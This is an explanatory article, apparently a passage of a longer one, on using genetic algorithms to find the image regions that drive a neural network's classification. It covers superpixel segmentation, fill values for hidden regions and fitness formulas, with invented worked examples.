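# Genetic algorithms for finding the image regions behind a neural network's prediction

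## Background: explaining one prediction by choosing image regions

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for every class it has learned to tell apart. A genetic algorithm is a search method, inspired by natural selection, that keeps many candidate solutions at once, discards the poor ones and recombines the good ones. It can help explain a single classification by finding a few patches of the picture that are enough to produce the network's answer, or whose removal changes it. To find them, the algorithm runs many combinations of patches through the network.

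The network's last layer produces one raw score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, have 1,000 classes. A user might see that the network gives "tench" (a brownish freshwater fish) a probability of 93%, but not why. Looking at the network's internal values doesn't help much. *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2022) shows two of the internal maps that a network called ResNet computes from a photograph of a Persian cat. The cat's outline is visible in both, but it is hard to tell what either map is for.

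*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines explaining a prediction as presenting text or pictures that give a person a qualitative understanding of how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. Its clearest example of why this is useful is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier got 94% of held-out posts right, but an explanation of one prediction showed that the prediction relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, 99% of which are in the Atheism class.

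An explanation of this kind is local, meaning that it applies to one input and may not hold for others. It should also be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model relies on, whether or not that looks sensible to a person. Complete faithfulness would generally take a full description of the model, so Ribeiro and colleagues only require the explanation to match the model's behaviour near the input.

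### Regions, masked images and what to look for

Explanation methods often divide an image into regions, also known as superpixels, because a photograph has too many pixels to treat separately and a single pixel means nothing to a viewer. Each region is a connected patch of similar pixels that the method shows or hides as a whole. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), this reduces thousands of pixels to a few hundred units while preserving the important object boundaries.

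Let U be the set of all n regions, and S the combination of regions left visible. S is recorded as a string of n zeros and ones, with a 1 for each visible region. The masked image for S is the original picture with every region outside S painted over with a fill value, such as black or grey. f(S) is the probability the network gives, on this masked image, to the class it predicted for the original picture. So f(U) is the original probability, and f of the empty combination is the probability of the same class when the whole picture is fill.

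One can then look for a small combination of regions that is sufficient, meaning that the network still puts the same class first when everything else is hidden. One can also look for a small combination that is necessary, or decisive, meaning that hiding it from the full picture changes the prediction. "Necessary" has a weaker meaning here than in logic, since the prediction may stay the same when only part of a decisive combination is hidden. A combination is decisive exactly when the regions outside it are not sufficient. SEDC, the method in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020), searches for small decisive combinations.

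The whole picture is always sufficient but explains nothing, so the size of a sufficient combination matters. A sufficient combination is minimal if removing any region makes it insufficient, and minimum if no smaller combination is sufficient. For example, if the eye of a fish is sufficient alone, and the fin and tail are sufficient only together, then the fin and tail are a minimal combination but not a minimum one, because the eye is a single region.

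The prediction can also stay the same while its probability changes. With 1,000 classes, the original class can still rank first when f(S) is far below f(U). Wang and colleagues found that hiding regions can also raise the network's confidence above its level on the full picture, presumably because some of the background counted against the predicted class. In their photograph of a tench, divided into 100 regions, the search kept the fish's red eye and most of the body but dropped the front fin. They suggest that the fin may be of little use for telling a tench from other fish. Another reading is that the fin is useful, but the network had enough evidence without it.

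### Attribution methods

Most explanation methods instead give every pixel or region a score for its influence on the prediction and draw the scores as a heat map. Two families of these attribution methods are the natural comparison for a search over combinations. Gradient-based methods use derivatives, which measure how much the output changes for a tiny change in the input or in an internal layer. Perturbation-based methods hide parts of the picture and record how the output changes. The two families are not sharply separate, because a gradient amounts to the effect of an infinitesimal perturbation (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020, *Explaining by Removing*).

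Grad-CAM is probably the best-known gradient method for images. The network's last convolutional layer outputs a stack of coarse maps, and Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the predicted class's score with respect to every cell of every map. It weights each map by the average derivative over its cells, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero. Nematzadeh, García-Nieto and colleagues (2025) class Grad-CAM as model-specific in *Model-agnostic local explanation* because it needs a convolutional network and access to the network's internals.

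Integrated gradients starts from a baseline picture, often an all-black one, and fades in the real picture in small steps. At each step it takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel. A pixel's attribution is the average of those derivatives, multiplied by the difference between its real value and its baseline value. The attributions of all pixels add up to the difference between the two pictures' class scores.

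Occlusion is the simplest of the perturbation methods. It hides one patch at a time and scores each patch by how far the probability falls.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which greys out many random selections of regions and records the network's probability for each masked image. It then fits a linear model to these probabilities, giving more weight to masked images closer to the original, and uses each region's coefficient as its score. The user decides beforehand how many regions the explanation may contain.

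RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) multiplies the picture by many random masks and records the output each time. A pixel's score is the average probability over the masks that left it visible. The masks have soft edges, which make the heat maps smooth, according to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025). The original paper, *RISE* (2018), reports better results than earlier methods on automatic tests of what drives the output, but only competitive results on a test that compares the heat map with human judgement.

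Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For an image, a region's Shapley value is the average rise in the probability when that region is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the regions one at a time. Calculating it exactly requires f(S) for every possible combination of regions. *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* (Zhou and Hu, 2023) explains that the widely used method SHAP avoids this by estimating the values through sampling and regression.

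Covert and colleagues show that 26 explanation methods can each be described by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarise each feature's influence. Occlusion and RISE both replace what they hide with zeros and examine the prediction, so they differ only in how they summarise influence.

### What a ranking of single regions can miss

The summary causes the problem because it reduces the network's behaviour on whole combinations of regions to one number per region. For example, two networks might recognise owls only by their eyes. The first gives "owl" a probability of 0.9 if at least one eye is visible, while the second does so only if both are. Otherwise, each network gives "owl" a probability of 0.1 and predicts another class.

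| | Either eye is enough | Both eyes needed |
|---|---|---|
| f with no eye visible | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| f with one eye visible | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| f with both eyes visible | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Occlusion score of each eye | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each eye | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Minimum sufficient combination | one eye | both eyes |
| Minimum decisive combination | both eyes | one eye |

For the network that needs only one eye, occlusion gives each eye a score of zero, the same as a patch of sky, although hiding both destroys the prediction. Shapley values identify the eyes but give them the same scores in both networks. In the network that needs only one eye, the first eye revealed adds the full 0.8 and the second adds nothing. In the network that needs both, the first adds nothing and the second adds the full 0.8. Each eye therefore averages 0.4 in either network, and the scores don't show whether one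 eye is enough. A linear model like LIME's has a related difficulty, since it must add a fixed amount per eye and neither network works that way. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

The owl networks are invented, and only experiments can show how often real networks behave this way. A ranking can also be used to build a combination of regions. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) ranks pixels by their responsibility for the output, then builds up an explanation until the network gives the same output as on the whole image. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) does something similar with superpixels, keeping those that contain enough highly scored pixels and choosing the cut-off so that the prediction stays the same. Checking the network's output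 solves the problem in the owl example because it shows when to stop adding regions, but the resulting set may still be larger than necessary. If a network needs only one eye and one wing, and both eyes rank above both wings, working down the list selects two eyes and a wing.

### Genetic algorithms in plain words

The alternative is to judge whole combinations of regions directly, but n regions make 2^n combinations, which is more than 10^30 for 100 regions. A genetic algorithm evaluates only a few thousand of them.

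A genetic algorithm begins with a population of random strings of zeros and ones. Each string, called a chromosome, represents one candidate combination of visible regions. The algorithm builds the masked image for each candidate, runs that image through the network and computes the candidate's fitness, a score for comparing it with the others. In the simplest version, fitness is f(S). The algorithm then selects parents, favouring fitter candidates. In tournament selection, for instance, it draws a few candidates at random and keeps the fittest.

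Crossover mixes two parents. For a picture with eight regions, cutting the parents 11010000 and 00011010 after the fourth digit and swapping their tails gives the children 11011010 and 00010000. Mutation flips an occasional digit at random, which can bring back a region that the whole population has lost. The children make up the next generation, and the network scores them in turn. The cycle repeats, typically for a set number of generations, and the best string is used as the explanation.

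In *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2025) give several reasons why genetic algorithms suit this task. They need no derivatives or access to the network's internals, so they work even on a model available only through an online interface. A string of zeros and ones naturally represents a choice of features. Genetic algorithms can also use a population to optimize conflicting goals at once, such as few regions and high confidence. The result is then a Pareto front, the set of candidates for which no other candidate is better on one goal and at least as good on the others.

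A genetic algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best combination, though, and two runs with different random starts may end with different ones. Regions that matter only jointly are also harder to find. When the owl network needs both eyes, a string that shows only one scores no higher for it, so both have to appear together by chance. If every region starts out visible with probability one half, about a quarter of the initial strings will contain both eyes, which is plenty. Ten regions that matter only together would all appear in about one string in a thousand, so finding them depends on f(S) rising at least a little when only some of them are visible.

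### From EvEx to MOGAE

Evolutionary algorithms have been used to explain image classifiers since at least 2020, and several papers claim to have been first at some version of this. In May 2020, *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva, 2020) presented EvEx. EvEx uses NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for problems with several goals, to evolve the three settings of the program that cuts a tissue image into regions, rather than combinations of regions. LIME produces the explanations.

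A group around Bin Wang in Wellington seems to have been the first to evolve the choice of regions itself. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2021) published a two-page conference paper, *Evolving local interpretable model-agnostic explanations for deep neural networks in image classification*, in July 2021. Wang and colleagues published the full account in November 2022. They call the method E-LIME and say that, to the best of their knowledge, it is the first to evolve such explanations for image-classifying networks. A thesis on the same work, *Evolving Deep Neural Networks with Explanations for Image Classification*, also states that nobody had used evolutionary computation for this kind of local explanation. That claim is too broad because EvEx was already in print, but it holds if it means evolving the regions shown. A multi-objective version, which Zhou and Hu date to 2022, uses NSGA-II to search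 for explanations that combine few regions with high confidence.

*Ensemble-based genetic algorithm explainer with automized image segmentation* (2023), online since 5 February 2023, introduced the next method, EGAE, which runs several genetic algorithms on differently divided versions of a skin image and combines their results by voting. Its successor, MOGAE, replaces the repeated runs with a single run of NSGA-II; the paper appeared online in November 2024 and in the journal's 2025 volume. In that paper, Nematzadeh and colleagues say that, as far as they know, EGAE was the first model-agnostic image explainer to use an evolutionary algorithm and MOGAE is the first built on NSGA-II. Earlier work contradicts both claims, since Wang's group preceded EGAE by 19 months and its multi-objective method had already used NSGA-II for the same purpose. EvEx had used NSGA-II even earlier, though only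 to tune LIME.

*Genetic Algorithm for Interpretability in Vision Language Models* (Barreto, Oliveira and colleagues, September 2025) extended the approach to models that relate images to text. Its algorithm picks out the regions of an image that are closest in meaning to a written description, or furthest from it. The regions it chose matched the descriptions better than those from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and several other attribution methods. This is unsurprising, because the algorithm maximises that match.

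## Dividing the image into regions and hiding the rest

To score candidates, a genetic algorithm needs the image divided into regions and a fill value to replace the pixels in hidden regions. The user normally fixes both before the search starts. The search cannot correct a bad choice, because every candidate uses the same regions and fill value.

### Clustering pixels with SLIC

A common way to divide the image is SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), which Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011) introduced in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*. SLIC groups pixels that have similar colours and lie close together, describing each pixel by three numbers for colour and two for position. For an image of N pixels and a requested number of regions n, it places n starting centres on a grid with spacing g = √(N/n). A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels cut into 49 regions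 therefore has centres 32 pixels apart. SLIC then shifts each centre slightly, to the nearby spot where colour changes least, so that no region starts on an edge.

Every pixel joins the centre with the smallest distance D:

D = √(d_c² + (d_s / g)² · m²)

Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels, and m is the compactness setting, which controls how much position counts. Suppose g is 32 and a pixel lies near two centres. The first is 16 pixels away with a colour difference of 10, and the second is 24 pixels away with a colour difference of 2. With m at its default of 10, the combined distances are 11.2 and 7.8, so the pixel joins the second centre, which is farther away but closer in colour. With m at 40, they are 22.4 and 30.1, so it joins the first. Raising m therefore turns ragged regions that follow the outlines in the picture into tidy blocks that cut across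 them.

After assigning every pixel to a centre, SLIC moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, then reassigns the pixels. Achanta and colleagues found that ten rounds are enough for most images. The method is fast because it compares each centre only with pixels in a surrounding square of side 2g. A final step assigns pixels cut off from the rest of their region to a neighbouring region.

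With about 500 regions per photograph, SLIC's borders came within two pixels of 82% of the edges that people had drawn. An older method by Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, which merges similar neighbouring pixels, reached 84%. However, users can't directly control the number of regions it produces, and the regions vary greatly in size.

### How the number of regions limits the answer

A search over regions can only return whole regions. Suppose an object fills a tenth of the picture and the user asks for ten regions of roughly equal size. The search could isolate the object only if one region matched its outline. More likely, the object lies across three or four regions, and a combination that covers it shows 30% or 40% of the picture, most of it background. A viewer can't tell whether the prediction depended on that background or whether it was included only because it shares regions with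 the object. A "minimum" set of regions is therefore minimum only for a given division of the image.

With 100 regions, the object spans about ten, which include only a thin rim of background around it. However, the search is much larger than with ten regions. Ten regions make only 1,024 combinations, which a computer can try one by one without a genetic algorithm. Hiding a very small region also hardly changes the picture, so f(S) barely changes and gives the search little information about which digit to flip.

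### How much the segmentation changes an explanation

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tested this on LIME in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*. They trained a network to recognise malaria in images of blood cells and took 85 infected cells that it classified correctly, each with a single visible sign of the parasite. For each cell, they used the Jaccard coefficient to compare LIME's top-scoring region with the area people had marked as relevant. The coefficient is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together.

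Schallner and colleagues scored segmentation methods by how closely the resulting patches matched human markings. LIME's default method, Quick-Shift, scored 0.52, compared with 0.86 for Felzenszwalb's method, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for Compact-Watershed, which grows regions outward from seed points. But they had tuned the other methods' settings to maximise this score, and when they tuned Quick-Shift too, it rose to 0.89, so most of the gap came from the settings rather than the algorithm. The top scores are surprisingly high for a match between machine-drawn and human-drawn shapes, and the calculation may have counted the background that both shapes leave out. The study also measures agreement with people, which is not the same as faithfulness to the network. Schallner and colleagues expect the ranking to change for images whose important features are large and uneven.

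Pihlgren and Främling (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*. They assembled more than 300 variants of perturbation-based attribution from interchangeable parts and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, which took close to a billion model evaluations. To score a variant, they hid pixels in order of their supposed influence, once starting with the least influential and once with the most, and took the difference in average probability, which is larger for better explanations. With thousands of random masks per image, the scoring formulas of LIME, SHAP, RISE and a fourth method all scored between 24.0% and 25.8%. The segmentation and the smoothing of the mask edges mattered more. If someone compares a genetic algorithm with LIME and gives the two different regions, the regions may affect the result more than the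 search does.

### Regions taken from the classifier itself

SLIC follows the edges in a picture whether or not they matter to the network. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, instead cluster the network's internal activations. They take the outputs of several layers, enlarge them to a common size, join them into one list of numbers per pixel, and group the pixels with k-means, the clustering method on which SLIC is based. In one photograph of a car with a person in it, their method grouped the person with the wheels. None of the network's ten classes was "human", so Boubekki and colleagues interpret this grouping as a sign that the network made little use of the person. That interpretation is fragile, because the method gave the person her own region when it was set to produce more clusters.

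Their test on bird photographs is more persuasive. They averaged existing heat maps over the new regions and checked whether a box around the highlighted area overlapped the bird's true box by at least 70%. For Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, the success rate rose from 9.9% to 31.0%, while averaging over SLIC regions added only about one percentage point. When only 30% overlap was required, the new regions slightly lowered the success rate for three of the five attribution methods. Locating the bird is also only indirect evidence of what the network used. The regions vary between runs because k-means starts at random, and computing them requires access to the network's internals, which a genetic algorithm otherwise doesn't need.

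Averaging over regions can also make explanations more stable. In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared gradient maps from pairs of separately trained networks and found that the maps were much more alike after averaging within superpixels. Averaging within any fixed groups reduces noise, which explains some of this effect, but the shape of the groups affected faithfulness. When Gong and colleagues started from a blank image and revealed pixels in order of importance, the average probability was 62.9% with superpixels, 58.0% with squares, 54.2% with single pixels and 42.9% with random groups. Regions that were too large reduced both stability and faithfulness. The best range on ImageNet was 1,000 to 2,000 regions, at least ten times as many as Wang and colleagues used for the tench. A division that suits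 averaging gradients may be far too fine for a search over combinations of regions.

### EvEx: evolving the segmentation

EvEx uses a genetic algorithm to tune the settings that made such a difference in the malaria study. Each chromosome holds the three settings of Felzenszwalb's method: a scale that indirectly controls region size, the strength of an initial blur, and a minimum region size. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues used EvEx on 96-by-96-pixel images of lymph node tissue, with a network that detects metastases (cancer that has spread from elsewhere).

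To score a chromosome, EvEx cuts the patch with those settings and runs LIME on the resulting regions, using 200 masked images with black fill. NSGA-II then pursues three objectives:

- a close fit between LIME's linear model and the network's outputs
- a high weight for the top-scoring region
- a small area for that region

The third objective is essential because a single region that covers nearly the whole patch gets an excellent fit and a high weight without showing which part of the patch matters. Its weight is high because hiding it destroys the prediction. In the run that Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues plotted, most of the random starting population had this fault, with top regions covering between 30% and 100% of the patch.

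The population holds 80 chromosomes and evolves for up to 200 generations, stopping early if 70 generations pass without a new Pareto front. The final front contained 37 segmentations on average, each with its own LIME heat map. EvEx averages these maps pixel by pixel to show what many good explanations have in common, rather than relying on one. The drawback is that the average is not a member of the front, so the algorithm never scores the map the user sees.

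LIME draws its masks at random, so the same chromosome could receive a different score each time it was evaluated. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues fixed the random seed within each run and ran the method with four different seeds on each of eight patches. To measure agreement, they divided the standard deviation of each pixel's weight across the four runs by its mean. Among pixels with a mean weight above 0.5, this ratio never much exceeded 0.3. In seven of the eight patches, the most strongly weighted area lay inside the region that pathologists had marked as tumour.

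The agreement between runs is encouraging, but the cut-off makes it look stronger than it is. A pixel with a weight of 0.9 in two runs and zero in the other two has a mean of 0.45, so it drops out of the comparison even though its weight differs greatly between runs. The comparison also covers only eight patches, and each run took six to eight hours, mostly because of LIME. EvEx shows that a search can find usable segmentation settings without human markings. But its heat maps don't show whether any combination of regions is sufficient for the prediction, because EvEx never tests one.

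### What to paint over a hidden region

A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so a hidden region has to be filled with other pixels. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes seven fills and their side effects. The table groups these fills and adds another, content generated by a separate network trained to complete pictures.

| Fill | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
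|---|---|---|
| Black or white | Colour and texture | A flat, unnatural patch that may attract the network's response |
| Mean colour of the training images | Colour and texture | A flat patch, though a less glaring one |
| Blur | Fine detail | Most of the region's average colour |
| Opposite hue | The original colour | Edges, texture and shape |
| Random noise | Colour and texture | Visible static |
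| Blurred noise | Colour and texture | A smooth patch without content |
| Generated content | The object, if it works | Whatever the generator invents, possibly the object again |

The method of Tokas and colleagues uses a second model to find the fill that best hides the concept in each image. This is reasonable given the table, since the best fill depends on what it covers, and black, for example, hides dark hair poorly.

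A flat patch can also act as evidence. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out randomly chosen squares in a photograph of a flatworm, and the network ResNet-50 classified it as "crossword puzzle", a label that fits the pattern of black squares. Across many images, masking pushed the network toward a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Such masked pictures are off-distribution, meaning that they look unlike anything in the training data, and the network's outputs on them are unreliable. With a quarter of the image hidden, ResNet-50's outputs were largely unrelated to the image's content.

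Hiding scattered patches is particularly harmful to accuracy. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that hiding random squares reduced accuracy faster than hiding the most important parts of the picture first. The important parts tend to lie together, so blacking them out creates a less maze-like pattern. This is a problem for a genetic algorithm because its first generation typically consists of random strings that hide about half the regions, scattered across the picture. Later generations move toward small combinations of visible regions, which leave most of the image covered by fill.

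The errors this causes depend on the goal. In a search for a sufficient combination, the fill may push the network toward another class. Regions that should be enough then fail the test, and the search keeps extra ones only to break up the fill's pattern. In a search for a decisive combination, the prediction may change because of the fill rather than because of what it covers. Jain and colleagues saw ResNet-50's predictions change quickly even when they hid the least relevant squares first.

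The fill can also favour the original class. Boubekki and colleagues ran a simple search that hid regions one by one while trying to keep the class score high. On one photograph of a bird, the search hid the bird first, but the network still recognised a bird from the black silhouette against the visible background. Anyone who looked only at the remaining regions would conclude that the network identifies birds by their surroundings. A high f(S), even one above f(U), therefore does not prove that the visible regions supplied the evidence.

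### When only the fill changes

Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same images with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked squares for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random selections would.

*Inpainting Insights*, by Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), uses a photograph of a band-aid to show that the way hidden regions are filled can change which region LIME ranks first. None of the eight flat fills they tried, including black and the region's own mean colour, put the band-aid first. It ranked first when a picture-completion network called LaMa filled the hidden regions. Lindl and colleagues explain that a flat fill fails when its colour resembles the original or when the region's outline reveals the object. Their evidence that the band-aid is the right answer is only suggestive, because it comes from a gradient map.

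The same thing can change the winner in a search over combinations. Imagine a picture with three regions, of which the search may show only one, and the following invented values of f(S) for the class "band-aid":

| Region left visible | Fill: the region's own mean colour | Fill: generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Finger | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Background | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Hiding the band-aid with the mean-colour fill leaves a beige strip of the same shape. On a finger, this strip still looks like a band-aid, so the search selects the finger as the most important region. Filling the area with generated skin removes the strip, and the search then selects the band-aid. The image, network, regions and search are the same in both columns.

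### Generated fills and other remedies

Lindl and colleagues filled the hidden regions with generated content, and by one measure of realism their masked images were much closer to real photographs than LIME's. A poor generator can produce less realistic images than flat colour does, as an older one, DeepFill, did on the same measure. With generated fill, LIME also took about 12 seconds per explanation instead of 4, and its rankings varied slightly more between runs.

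A good generator can also restore what it should remove. In one photograph, slivers of three rose hips remained visible at the edge of the hidden area, and LaMa redrew the fruit from them. Enlarging the hidden area by eight pixels solved the problem, and the network's confidence dropped sharply. But enlarged regions overlap their neighbours, so one digit of the chromosome no longer controls exactly one region. Balasubramanian and Feizi raise the same concern about a dog's snout, which a generator may put back because that is the most likely thing to find on a dog's face. The risk should grow as fewer regions stay visible. If only the eye of a fish is visible, the generator has to fill in the rest of the picture, and if it draws a fish, the eye will look sufficient for the prediction.

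*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2021) avoids blacking out hidden regions by filling them from a generated alternative image. For a chest X-ray with fluid around the lung, the method generates a healthy version of the same X-ray and replaces each hidden region with its healthy counterpart. The differences between the two versions also help define the regions. The method can then test which regions lead the network to classify the X-ray as diseased rather than healthy, which is a clearer question than what happens when part of a lung turns black. It needs a generator trained for the purpose, and its explanations are only as good as the healthy images the generator produces.

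Other remedies change how the network handles hidden regions. A vision transformer splits the picture into square patches and processes them as a set, so one can leave out the hidden patches. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer treated this way usually kept its prediction or gave a related one. Balasubramanian and Feizi do something similar for convolutional networks, passing the mask through the network along with the picture so that each layer uses only the visible part. With this method, ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly when half of the image was hidden. These techniques require access to the model's internals. Training the network on masked images also helps, but the explanation then describes the retrained network, not the original.

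When a model returns only probabilities, the user has to choose a fill but can check how much the choice matters by testing the winning combination of regions under other fills. Testing six others takes only six more model evaluations, compared with the thousands the search has already used. If the regions are sufficient under black but not under blur or noise, the black fill probably contributed to the result.

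## Fitness: what the search rewards

Once the regions and the fill value are fixed, the result of a genetic search depends mainly on its fitness formula. Published methods use several formulas, which can favour different combinations of regions in the same picture.

### A picture with four regions

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as "sheep", and the photograph has four regions: head, body, grass and sky. The table gives invented values of f(S), the probability of "sheep", for all 16 combinations of visible regions. Grass and sky share a column because they have the same effect. The network keeps the label "sheep" when f(S) is at least 0.5.

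| Visible animal parts | No background | Grass or sky | Grass and sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Body | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Head | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Head and body | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The background raises the probability when only the body is visible, perhaps because a woolly shape on a meadow is probably a sheep, but lowers it slightly when the head is visible. Showing more of a picture can therefore lower the network's confidence, and sometimes change its answer. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives the example of a ladybug that ResNet-50 recognises from a small patch of pixels. Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the answer to a newt, although the network classifies the whole photograph as a ladybug.

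### Confidence alone

The simplest fitness is the probability itself:

fitness(S) = f(S)

Wang and colleagues use this formula in E-LIME. For the sheep, it selects the head and body, which give a probability of 0.95. The formula doesn't include the number of regions, so it doesn't favor smaller selections. It favors keeping a region that raises the probability by even a thousandth, and dropping a region only if it lowers the probability. A region that makes no difference may be kept or dropped by chance. Here the grass and sky lower the probability, but if the whole picture had scored 0.96, the search would have returned the whole picture.

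This affects how to interpret a region's absence from an explanation. E-LIME's explanation of ResNet's "Persian cat" prediction left out the left eye, nose and mouth, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the other regions were already enough. But this fitness doesn't reward the search for stopping once it has enough regions. The nose may have lowered the probability or made no difference, or the search may have missed a better combination.

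The formula can also explain a different prediction from the one the network made. MobileNet, a small network, gave the full photograph of a Samoyed dog a probability of only 0.52, while E-LIME's best masked images averaged 0.99 over 30 runs. Wang and colleagues treat such increases as a reason for users to trust the prediction. That seems wrong, because the search was designed to raise the probability. A user might want to know why the network was so unsure about the full photograph, but this fitness function favours removing the regions that would show why.

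### Necessity alone

A search for decisive regions hides the candidate and leaves everything else visible. Writing U∖S for the regions outside S, the fitness is:

fitness(S) = 1 − f(U∖S)

Hiding the head leaves a probability of 0.55, so the head scores 0.45. The body scores 0.35, and the two together score 0.95. But the whole picture scores 0.98, because hiding everything leaves only the fill, which looks even less like a sheep than grass and sky do. A search that rewards only necessity therefore selects all four regions, which doesn't explain the prediction. Necessity usually needs a limit on size even more than confidence does.

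### A price for size

One remedy is to add a term that rewards small combinations. Nematzadeh and colleagues do this in the preliminary search of MOGAE, which divides the picture into h = 5 regions and scores every combination with at least one region visible, 31 in all:

fitness(S) = 0.2 × (h − |S| + 1)/h + 0.8 × f(S)

Here |S| is the number of visible regions. The size term equals 1 for a single region and falls by 1/h with each additional one. With the sheep's four regions, the two leading candidates score:

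- head: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.76
- head and body: 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.91

The search selects the head and body together. If the user swaps the weights, it selects the head alone, which scores 0.94 against 0.79 for the pair.

The weights determine how much a region must raise the probability for adding it to improve the fitness. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the increase must exceed 0.25/h, or about 0.06 for four regions. Adding the body when the head is already visible raises the probability by 0.25, so the search keeps the body. With the weights swapped, the threshold is 4/h, which equals 1 for four regions, so adding a second region could never improve the fitness.

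Nematzadeh and colleagues chose 0.2 and 0.8 by experiment, and there is no reason to expect the same values to suit every network. The choice also affects MOGAE's final explanation, because the method's last step removes everything outside the combination that this preliminary search selected.

A weighted sum also lets small size make up for a lost prediction. With the swapped weights, the grass alone scores 0.81, more than the head and body together, although the network gives "sheep" a probability of only 4% when it sees just the grass. A completely hidden picture would have a size term of 1.25 and a total of 1.00, higher than the head's score. MOGAE avoids this only because it never tests the empty combination. Multi-objective searches, such as the one Zhou and Hu describe, don't need weights because they return a Pareto front of sizes and confidences.

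### Keeping the label as a condition

The search can instead make the label a requirement and look for the smallest combination that meets it. For the sheep, the smallest sufficient combination is the head, which keeps the label with a score of 0.70. The smallest decisive combination is the head and body, because the network still predicts "sheep" when only one of them is hidden.

The condition alone makes a poor fitness, since every candidate that fails it gets the same score and the search can't tell which failures came close. One solution is to use two scales for n regions:

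- fitness(S) = f(S) if the label is lost
- fitness(S) = 1 + (n − |S|)/n if the label is kept

The body then scores 0.40, the whole picture 1.00, the head and body 1.50, and the head 1.75. Any candidate that keeps the label scores higher than any that loses it, and among those that keep it, smaller ones score higher.

MOGAE's main search applies a similar condition at the end, when it marks each candidate as valid or invalid and lets only the valid ones vote on the final explanation. However, this test compares the network's answer with the image's real class. If the network has misclassified the image, the test favours regions that support the correct class rather than the prediction that needs explaining.

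A stricter condition requires the probability to reach a threshold τ, fixed in advance. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) uses a method called Sufficient Input Subsets, which looks for a minimal set of pixels S with f(S) ≥ τ. For the sheep, the smallest qualifying combination is the head if τ is between 0.55 and 0.70, and the head and body if τ is between 0.70 and 0.95. Above 0.95, no combination qualifies, including the whole picture.

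Keeping the label can be a very weak requirement. In one example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet-50 gives a photograph of a washbasin a probability of 0.6. A small patch alone keeps "washbasin" in first place, but with a probability of only 0.04. Kelly and Chockler therefore also define explanations that must reach a chosen fraction δ of the original probability. With δ = 0.5, the washbasin patch would need a probability of at least 0.3, so it would fail.

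### Minimal and minimum combinations

The sheep picture has three minimal sufficient combinations, meaning that removing any region would make them insufficient: the head, the body with grass, and the body with sky. Only the head is also minimum (the smallest in number of regions), because each of the others contains two.

The same is true of decisive combinations. The head and body are the minimum, but the head, grass and sky are also minimal. Hiding all three leaves only the body, which lowers the probability to 0.40 and changes the label. Hiding any two of them leaves the probability at 0.52 or higher, so the label stays the same.

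According to *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025), most studies look for sufficient sets with as few features as possible because smaller sets are widely believed to be easier to interpret. But a genetic algorithm usually can't show that no smaller sufficient set exists.

Users can at least trim the answer by hiding each remaining region in turn and leaving it hidden if the network keeps the label. For the head and body, one extra model evaluation shows that the head is enough. The result depends on the order, though. A user who starts from the whole picture and hides the head first (0.55) and the grass second (0.52) ends with the body and sky. That combination is minimal, but it has two regions and omits the head.

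Trimming one region at a time can also miss a smaller combination that is sufficient. Since added regions can lower the probability, removing any one of three regions might leave a pair that fails, even though one of the three is sufficient by itself. Formal definitions therefore require every smaller subset to fail, and a combination of ten regions has more than 1,000 such subsets.

### The definition from actual causality

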